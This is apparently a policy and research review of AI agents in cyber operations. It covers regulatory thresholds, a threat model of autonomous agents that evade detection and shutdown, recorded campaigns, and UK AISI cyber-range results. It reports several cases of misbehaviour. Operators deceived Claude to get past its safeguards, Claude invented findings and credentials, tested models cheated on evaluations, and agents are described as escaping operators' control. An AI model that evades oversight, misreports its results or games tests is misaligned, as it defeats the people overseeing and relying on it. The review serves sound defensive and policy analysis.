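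Most duties in the European Union's AI Act instead apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk, largely according to their intended use, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. This method is a poor fit for misuse, because nobody markets an agent for extortion. They find that the Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse, whereas the code of practice, which is voluntary guidance for companies that provide general-purpose models, calls for extensive measures to prevent it. Legislators have also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

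Agents create another difficulty for the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. But an operator can give a model a new scaffold, more tools and a longer memory months later. In its assessments, OpenAI treats the abilities found in a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do in real misuse, because scaffolds keep improving. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves much to the company's judgement.

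### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, has built a threat model around agents that need almost no operator. *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article by institute researchers in Just Security, uses the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that run whole cyber campaigns independently, at the level of the most sophisticated criminal groups and state hackers. To meet the institute's minimum, an agent must be able to run an operation that would take ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million. This is the middle level of the RAND Corporation's scale, on which the top level involves up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. The article gives a looser minimum of "roughly tens" of hackers and at least $1 million, so the boundary is approximate.

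Skill at breaking into networks is only half of what such an agent would need. It would also have to sustain itself, which the institute divides into five core tactics:

- setting up and maintaining the computers and software it runs on
- coordinating many copies of itself
- obtaining computing power and money
- avoiding detection and shutdown
- adapting its methods and improving its own abilities.

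A human operator could do some of this work, such as providing the computers, but each contribution leaves evidence that might identify the operator. The institute therefore expects that even people who keep control of their agents may prefer to give them more autonomy.

It expects states to build such agents first, because they have the money and expertise. Contractors who work for states might follow early, with weaker supervision and sometimes criminal business of their own. Criminal groups would join as costs fall, and activists and terrorists might too. Security companies are another possible source. They already build agents that test clients' defences, and criminals have repeatedly abused Cobalt Strike, a legitimate tool for such tests.

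In this threat model, agents remove the labour bottleneck. The article cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, once the initial technical resources ran out. If skilled labour limits even a major state at war, agents could matter as much to states as to beginners. But Russia may also have used up the access to Ukrainian networks that it had prepared in advance, which an agent would need time to replace.

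The institute's model also assumes that AI progress will continue at its measured rate and that success in tests carries over to defended networks. In the measurements it uses, the length of the tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months for software and every eight months for cyber work. Extrapolating from these gives a rough arrival date between 2028 and 2030. OpenAI's finding about Astra supports the view that offensive skill is advancing quickly, but it concerns a model with "the right tools and access". It is not evidence that a model could find its own computers, pay for them and stay hidden for months.

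In 2025, Dubber and Lazar reached a similar view of military agents. They judged that specialised AI tools could already handle, or nearly handle, every stage of the kill chain except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access. The main missing piece was a reliable module to direct these tools towards a goal. GTG-20006's workflows have since covered most stages of real operations, although people still chose the targets. Progress has been faster on that part of the gap than on self-sufficiency.

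Most criminals don't need an agent this capable. A lone extortionist can rent computing power and a model with a stolen card, and can stop when the police get close. The institute acknowledges that weaker systems can also change cybersecurity, but it chose a high threshold because systems above it bring new dangers, including agents that escape their operators' control. As a threat model for misuse, the threshold fits the most capable future attackers better than typical ones.

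### Putting numbers on a threat model

A quantitative risk model starts from the same list of steps. Its builders ask experts for a best guess and a range for how often each step succeeds without AI. They then show the experts what an AI can do and ask for new estimates. In many such exercises, the experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible losses.

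Uncertainty grows quickly in these calculations. Suppose the best guess for each of the four factors in the formula could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a multiplicative scale, the product could be off by a factor of about nine (3 to the power of √4). If all four errors point the same way, for example because the experts share a mistaken view of how criminals work, the product could be off by a factor of 81.

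Comparing expected harm with and without agents is more reliable than estimating the absolute loss, because many of the errors cancel. Someone who misjudges the number of extortionists will misjudge it in both cases, so the ratio between the two results depends only on how much agents change each factor. In the earlier example, agents raised each factor by half, which raised expected harm about fivefold. If each of those increases is uncertain by a factor of 1.2, the overall increase is between roughly 3.5-fold and 7.3-fold, while the estimate of the absolute loss might still be wrong by a factor of nine.

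Murray and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found that risk rose in most of their scenarios. The direction of that change is more credible than its size, particularly because language models supplied most of the estimates.

Developers could also use expected harm to set thresholds that do not mention human involvement. If an operator spends an hour checking an agent's work, the check raises both the chance of success and the cost of each attempt, and the formula accounts for both. The threshold could then be a particular increase in expected harm, however the operator and the agent divided the work. Current estimates are too rough to justify a precise limit, and a company under commercial pressure could choose assumptions that keep its model below the limit.

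### Harm done with slight supervision

One objection to the words "without human intervention" is that a criminal has no reason to avoid helping the agent, and a little help can be enough. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal opinion essay whose writers say they are not experts in AI, argues that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage. Anthropic reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, which supports this argument.

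The twelve-step example in the previous section shows how a test could miss such harm. The agent completed the workflow 23% of the time alone, but 73% of the time when the operator checked the two hard steps. If a developer tested only unattended runs and classed the agent as dangerous if it succeeded in at least half of them, it would pass as safe, even though two short checks by an operator would raise its success rate above that threshold.

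In OpenAI's policy, the objection applies mainly to the Critical thresholds. The High cyber threshold covers models that remove bottlenecks to larger operations, whether or not a person checks the work, and the High biological threshold is written for cases where a person does the work. A model that is dangerous only with a person's help can therefore still trigger safeguards before release. It would not trigger the stronger Critical safeguards during development, even if a few minutes of help made it as destructive as a model that needed none.

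A threshold for unattended work is worth keeping, partly because unattended tests are easier to repeat. When a person helps during a test, the result depends on that person's skill, so two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same model. Success in an unattended test is also strong evidence of danger, because a model that can complete an attack alone can generally do so with help. Failure is much weaker evidence of safety, so a developer who relies only on this test will tend to warn of the danger too late.

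Removing the person also changes the scale of the threat. In the extortion example, the hours the operator spent on each victim limited the number of victims, so cutting those hours from ten to two multiplied that number by five. As the hours approach zero, the limits become money, computing power and the supply of victims. This justifies placing an agent that needs no supervision at a separate level from one that needs slight supervision.

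But the difference is one of degree, and a threshold could specify how much human help it allows. For example, it might apply to a model that can complete a given attack with at most two hours' help from someone with ordinary IT skills. Testers could run each attack both unattended and with this fixed amount of help, giving every model the same written hints to reduce variation between helpers. The developer would then apply the threshold to the better result.

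## Cyber operations carried out by agents

Tests show what an agent could do for an attacker with a fixed amount of help, so recorded attacks are needed to show how much help attackers actually give. In mid-2025 a person still directed most of the work, but by late 2026 some attackers were letting agents carry out whole stages of an attack unsupervised. AI companies and security firms wrote nearly all the accounts of these attacks, usually about their own investigations, so it matters who else has checked each one.

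### Extortion with Claude Code

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude Code helped find weak points, get into networks and collect passwords. It also went through stolen financial records to suggest how much a victim could pay.

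Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the criminal's intrusions started from compromised VPNs, the services that let staff reach an office network from outside, and that people remained "very much in the loop". In this style of attack, which Anthropic calls "vibe hacking", the operator gives the agent a general goal, such as finding a use for a stolen password, and lets it write and run code until something works. The case falls between single-step execution and a supervised campaign, and the account of it is Anthropic's own.

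### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

An operator entered a target, and Claude split the attack into small technical tasks for sub-agents, which mapped networks, looked for flaws and tested passwords at several organisations at once. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. People decided whether to move from reconnaissance to exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

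Anthropic reports that finding and exploiting a flaw took the agents one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took the agents two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the combined time for these two parts of the operation was about 1% to 14%, a little below the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work alone. The estimate is based on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. Nobody can type that fast, so the pace is good evidence that the agents worked without step-by-step direction. But the share of work is a poor measure of importance, since the agents did not exploit a flaw until the operator had spent a few minutes approving it.

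Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made findings up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic describes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Once the operators had the intelligence they wanted, they appear to have passed their access to other teams.

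Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts it found, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It could see only how the group used Claude, so its report does not cover anything the group did elsewhere.

### Four campaigns from Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 report does not give exact dates for most of the operations it covers.

GTG-20006, the group linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It was especially interested in drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

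When security companies learn to recognise a spy group's malware, the group normally has to spend time building a replacement. GTG-20006 gave that job to agents, which monitored whether security products detected its tools and reworked any that were detected. Scheduled jobs also renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud storage without human involvement. The operator made each targeting decision, directed the agents' movement through networks and revised their instructions. Anthropic says that this loop of monitoring and reworking tools lets attackers outpace defenders "at least in theory". That caution is appropriate because Anthropic does not report how often the reworked tools escaped detection.

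This campaign has some outside confirmation. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of how the group stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic cites that account for the method of attack, but not for the agents' part in it.

The Chinese-speaking operators of GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan province, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations. The group ran several workflows in parallel, some of which continued while the operators were away. In one, agents searched the software of network appliances for unknown flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the product. The agents found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. The group used its own laboratory to validate several flaws in a major security product.

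Another 13 agents gathered public material on a schedule, including American military and government documents, which a separate workflow summarised and scored. The operators were more involved in intrusions, where they did some of the work themselves. Anthropic found that they did this hands-on work only against victims inside China, although their automated workflows also covered foreign governments. They took student records from an education company and reached the live systems of a retailer.

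GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. One affiliate's automated system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left inside. When a credential worked, operators typically set a general goal and let the agents explore the victim's systems. In one intrusion, the attackers used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An affiliate also stole data from roughly 200 customers of a software provider. The same affiliate collected access tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

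The affiliates handled the business side themselves. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published it on a website to press for a ransom. One attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. Some of the affiliates' claims are unconfirmed, such as one that they could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

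GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist, used stolen access to AI models to attack 42 organisations linked to European politics over a month in the spring of 2026. Agents scouted targets, reviewed code and compared findings from different models. With Claude's help, the activist found a way to exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, and the exploit worked against at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform.

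The activist chose a political movement to attack and published the stolen data. Agents did much of the technical work, but not every attack succeeded. Up to two-thirds of the targets may have kept the activist out of their internal systems.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers and works with Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Some of its evidence therefore comes from the networks of organisations under attack, which AI developers usually cannot see.

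*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) described a suspected Chinese group that used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a lasting record of the targets' systems and switched between tools on its own, while the other looked for flaws and checked them. Google inferred that the group was moving towards minimal human oversight, but did not estimate how much of the work people had done.

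Google also found criminals preparing a mass attack that would exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The flaw let an attacker skip the second step of a login, though the criminals would still have needed valid passwords. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped to discover and exploit the flaw, partly because the attackers' code contained an invented severity score. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

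The most direct evidence of an agent working alone comes from an attacker's records. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which an agent running on a DeepSeek model attacked internet-facing software. Unit 42 recovered no instruction from the operator after the initial task, though the operator may have given one that the records did not preserve.

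Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, a security vendor's digest of what appears to be the same case, reports that the agent's first attack failed because the target's configuration did not match. The agent then changed its plan, searching for more valuable targets, choosing a different product and obtaining code to attack it. Login barriers blocked all its attempts against that product, and the operator went back to conventional methods against other systems.

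### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a more successful case. An attacker who appeared to be financially motivated used agents to collect thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations in under six hours.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a campaign that Mandiant traced. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions. The agents then scanned for weaknesses and harvested credentials. They also fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. The CyberWire lists the same tasks for the agents.

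ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents also carried out the original break-in. In SiliconANGLE's more detailed version, a person broke in by hand and wrote the instructions, and the agents carried out the middle of the attack at great speed. If ITPro is right, breaking in was no longer a bottleneck for the attacker.

Both versions support the claim that one attacker can now plan, build and run a large campaign in an afternoon. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's group, predicted in a statement to The Hacker News that criminals would gravitate to attacks that are "faster than we can respond to" (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). The number of credentials measures scale but not damage, because a stolen password causes a loss only when somebody uses or sells it.

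### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that attackers had for the first time used AI to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quotes this from the new edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The evidence came from a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. It held a system called exploit_agent, which used several AI models, some online and others running locally.

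An update that fixes a software flaw also reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who has not installed the update remains exposed. The operator had set exploit_agent to take advantage of this by comparing popular web applications before and after each update, working out what the maker had fixed, then writing and launching an attack. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in, such as scripts for exploring the internal network.

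The stolen data on the server suggest that the operator was most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google has not named the victims or said how many there were. NDTV notes that Google also has not established that an attack written by exploit_agent led to any of the thefts. The operator could have stolen the data by other means and kept it on the same server. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* concludes that the number of French sites the operator compromised cannot be determined from the published data.

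There is strong evidence that someone built a system to attack without approval at each step, and that the same person or group had real victims. Google says the system ran its attacks automatically. Public evidence does not yet prove a complete chain from one software update, through an attack the AI wrote, to a particular victim's stolen files.

Press coverage went further, and *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) treats the case as a completed attack by hackers known to speak Russian. The evidence for their language is a set of Russian comments in the configuration file, which Cybersecurity360 considers an unreliable sign of origin. Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l'IA trouver et exploiter* translates one comment as an instruction to enter the access keys for the AI models "yourself", in the file rather than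 in the chat. This reads like a chatbot's note to its user, though that is a guess. Either way, a person had to supply the keys, choose which software to watch and start the system.

Google's own forecast also fits poorly with the headlines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months, which implies that it does not count exploit_agent as one. The system also would not meet OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, because it targets flaws that companies have already fixed rather than unknown ones.

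In August 2026, two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, became public. Four days later, an attacker began a campaign that took control of 440 servers in 48 countries, according to Clubic, which cites figures from the monitoring company GreyNoise. The attacker gained control of the whole network at 12 victims, in the fastest case within five minutes. GreyNoise considers it likely that the attacker used AI to build and test the attack. Because this is not confirmed, the campaign is better evidence of how little time defenders have than of what agents did.

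The tools also have weaknesses. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* quotes Google's observation that agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and they leave traces that defenders can recognise. Business Standard, summarising the same findings, adds that attack code written by AI does not always work. After updates to the programming language PHP appeared in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attacks on the old version, probably written by AI, circulated online. They did not work, but security teams still had to check them.

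### Who did what at each stage

The table combines the accounts by Anthropic and Google Threat Intelligence Group.

| Stage | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Added targets to GTG-10007's list after each round of scanning | Chose the targets of GTG-1002, GTG-20006 and GTG-50029 |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several organisations' systems at once for GTG-1002 | Set the scope |
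| Preparing tools | Reworked GTG-20006's malware, searched for flaws for GTG-10007, and wrote attacks in exploit_agent | Built the frameworks and revised the instructions |
| Gaining entry | Tested and exploited flaws for GTG-1002 | Approved GTG-1002's attacks, and probably made the first break-in in the six-hour case |
| Moving through the network | Tried stolen credentials and worked out what each one opened | Authorised access to GTG-1002's most sensitive targets and directed GTG-20006's movements |
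| Taking data | Extracted and sorted it, in GTG-50014's case with almost no help | Approved what GTG-1002 took and reviewed the results |
| Using the data or making money | Suggested ransoms in the 2025 extortion case and helped to build GTG-50029's search service | Extorted victims, sold data, published it or passed access to other teams |

Agents were most independent in the middle of an attack, where results are easy to check: a password opens a system or it doesn't.

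### The dispute over GTG-1002

Sceptics of Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 could point out that outsiders were able to check little of it. The company did not name a victim, and it left out indicators of compromise, the network addresses and other traces that let defenders search their own records for the same attacker. It also gave the 80 to 90% figure without the underlying counts or a definition of a unit of "tactical work", so outsiders could not reproduce it.

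Some critics also distrusted the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those behind such studies of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it argues in the same document that such attacks make Claude crucial for defence. But the account is embarrassing for Anthropic, which admits that its safeguards failed for long enough to let a state-backed group attack about 30 organisations. It also admits that Claude invented results, including credentials, a detail that a pure advertisement would probably have left out.

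The security researcher Kevin Beaumont argued that the attackers were not inventing anything. Anthropic concedes much of this, saying that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools and put its own development work into connecting them. The disagreement is over whether connecting familiar tools, so that a few people can attack 30 organisations, is an important change. In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group still described malware that calls on a language model while it runs as "nascent". That is a different technique, but the description shows that outside evidence was still at an early stage.

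Later evidence answers some of the objections better than others. Anthropic was more open in September 2026, when it published indicators for several campaigns, including network addresses and malware names, which other defenders can use to look for those groups. The indicators add no information about GTG-1002, and the 80 to 90% figure remains the company's unverified estimate.

The objection about motives has lost some force because organisations with different interests have since found similar attacks. Google competes with Anthropic, and Unit 42 worked from an attacker's own session. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers intrusions that used ready-made agent frameworks, and Google has confirmed that attackers used two of them, CAIRN and PentAGI, against live targets. Anthropic had separately found attackers using PentAGI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that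 the FBI warned in November about attacks with another framework, ARTEX, whose victims included South Korean financial institutions.

Some of these sources also come from security and AI companies, which can gain from an alarming story. Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* alongside a promotion for its own AI defence product, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products. The FBI has less commercial interest, and attackers' own logs are harder to dismiss than a company's summary, so both deserve more weight.

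The later cases mostly support the critics' point about technique. In *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Hultquist told Hindustan Times that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed problems, but with much greater speed and scale. Exceptions include the new flaws that GTG-10007 and GTG-50029 exploited or found. Still, the use of old methods is not a strong reason to dismiss the threat, because an old method can reach many new victims once it becomes cheap, as the break-even calculation showed.

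In its 2025 account, Anthropic made the broad claim that agents can carry out most of the technical steps in a real intrusion while people make a few decisions. That claim now looks sound, but readers still have to trust Anthropic for the details of GTG-1002.

### A selected set of cases

Anthropic's case studies can't show how often agents succeed, because the company picked its most notable and novel cases. If agents completed one intrusion in ten thousand attempts, a case study might well describe the success and omit the failures. A broader sample, such as the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, is a better guide to ordinary misuse, though it too covers only people Anthropic caught.

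The outside evidence has a different bias, toward careless operators. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed. In October 2026, VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* described another exposed server, from which a single operator had supposedly run 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. VULONE is a security vendor describing its own discovery, and nobody else has confirmed these figures.

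A skilled group that runs open-weight models on well-protected machines would rarely appear in either kind of evidence. The published cases could therefore understate what the best operators do with agents, even though they exaggerate how well agents work for the average criminal.

Attacks on software flaws are increasing, and agents may have caused part of the rise. Business Standard reports Google's finding that the disclosure and exploitation of software flaws nearly doubled between January and August 2026. The average number of attacks on previously unknown flaws rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August. But defenders also use AI to find flaws, and every flaw they disclose gives attackers something to exploit, so these figures would rise even if criminals had not changed how they work.

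### What people kept for themselves

In Anthropic's 2026 cases, people remained heavily involved in selecting targets, reviewing results and making money, and their reasons differed by task.

The choice of target reflects what the operator wants. An agent can find a thousand vulnerable organisations, but somebody has to tell it which ministry a spy service needs to understand. Criminals who will rob anyone have less need to give such direction. The operator of exploit_agent could choose a web application to monitor, and the victims would in effect be whoever had not installed the update. Even so, the stolen data suggest that the operator preferred French sites.

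Operators review agents' results because agents make mistakes. GTG-1002's operators had to check whether stolen credentials worked, while GTG-50029 handed part of the checking to agents by having different models examine one another's findings. This cross-checking is most useful when the models make different mistakes, but a direct test, such as trying a password, is better still. Review therefore seems to be the human role most likely to shrink as agents improve.

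Ransom payments are harder to delegate to an agent than the break-in. An agent can suggest how much to demand, as one did in 2025. But a mistake in negotiating or collecting the ransom can lose the proceeds of the whole attack or lead the police to the operator, so even a criminal who leaves the break-in to agents has good reason to handle the payment personally.

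## Tests of cyber capability and of refusal

Tests, unlike published attacks, can show how often agents succeed, because testers count every attempt. An operator needs a model that can do the work and will not refuse it, so testers measure capability and refusal differently. They measure capability by trying to elicit the model's best performance, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. For refusal, they leave the safeguards on and ask for things the model should refuse.

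Much of the public evidence on ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. AISI tests that ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone.

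AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones, the last of which is the theft of data from a protected database. Each agent had standard security-testing tools and could process up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

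In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol has since achieved the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both nearly complete the whole attack.

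Ten attempts are too few to compare success rates precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The newer Mythos Preview's result on a second range, "Cooling Tower", is better evidence that it had improved. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version got stuck on the ordinary IT systems and never finished, while the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

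An unfinished run may still be useful to an attacker. An agent that stalls at step 22 has already done much of the work, and a skilled operator could take over from there. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such a record cannot show whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because an operator could easily remind the agent of the plan, but would need expertise to make up for a missing skill.

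### Cyber tasks completed at 80% reliability

AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. By this estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This is a stricter standard than METR's 50% time horizon. On the curve METR uses, with b equal to 1, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

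In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

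The test suite can no longer settle that question, because it gives only a lower bound on the ability of a model that passes everything. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and it also completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

The measure also covers a narrow range of skills. Each task is self-contained and tests something like finding flaws in a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. An agent could do well on all of them and still be unable to plan an intrusion across 20 machines. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The token limit is a fortieth of the one used on the ranges, which keeps results comparable over time but understates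 what newer models can do.

Cheating can also lead a score to overstate the skill a task was meant to test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI tested for cheating, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or prohibited actions. The same behaviour could make an agent more useful to criminals, who do not care whether it takes the intended route.

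### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", a network it had spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and the designers planted no route to it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected no public model to finish the range in 2026.

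Two models solved the simulation the first time AISI used it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even with so few runs, 12 straight successes imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions.

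The agents received only the objective. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of "just over five hours", which matches GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Both median costs are below the $500 per attempt in the earlier break-even example, but they exclude the cost of getting into a network and setting up the attack.

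A mistake in the network's configuration also helped the agents by letting them reach internal systems from the beginning, though without any passwords. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can take over a network like this one from the inside, but weak evidence that it could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

### What the ranges leave out

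Most of the differences between these ranges and a real company make the attack easier, but some make it harder.

| Difference from a real attack | Effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody watches the network or responds | Too high |
| The agent loses nothing by setting off alerts | Too high |
| The agent starts with access to the network | Too high, if the attacker still has to get in |
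| The Last Ones contains flaws that AISI planted | Too high |
| Zero Energy lacked one standard Windows protection and recent updates | Too high |
| No staff or customers depend on the services | Mostly too high, because the agent can break things unnoticed |
| No cloud services or neglected old systems | Unclear, because they bring both obstacles and weaknesses |
| The agent has a limited budget, a simple scaffold and no human help | Too low |

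The most important omission is probably the lack of defenders. If each of 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance of alerting someone, even an agent that never failed at a step would have only about a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed. But noticing an attack helps only if the defenders respond before it ends. An attentive security team would have most of a day to respond to the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, but a company that checks its alerts each morning might find the attack already over.

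A separate test suggests that stealth has improved less than the ability to break in. The security lab Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, the lab's own set of challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol overall but scored about the same on evasion, 52% against Sol's 51%.

AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the agents' skill, since a larger budget, a better scaffold or human guidance would probably help. But the results do not establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which may have defenders and give an attacker no head start. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any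 hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

### Models at OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol and some earlier models at its High level for cyber capability. In August 2026, while still testing Astra, OpenAI said that strong preliminary results meant it could not rule out the Critical level, so the label was a precaution at that point. OpenAI had made the claim firmer by 3 September, when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" and is the company's first model to do so. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has since given GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

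In one of the assessments that experts led for OpenAI, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in an operating system and built a working attack on its hardened core within 12 hours, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI has reported the flaws but is withholding the product names while systems may remain unpatched, which protects users but prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

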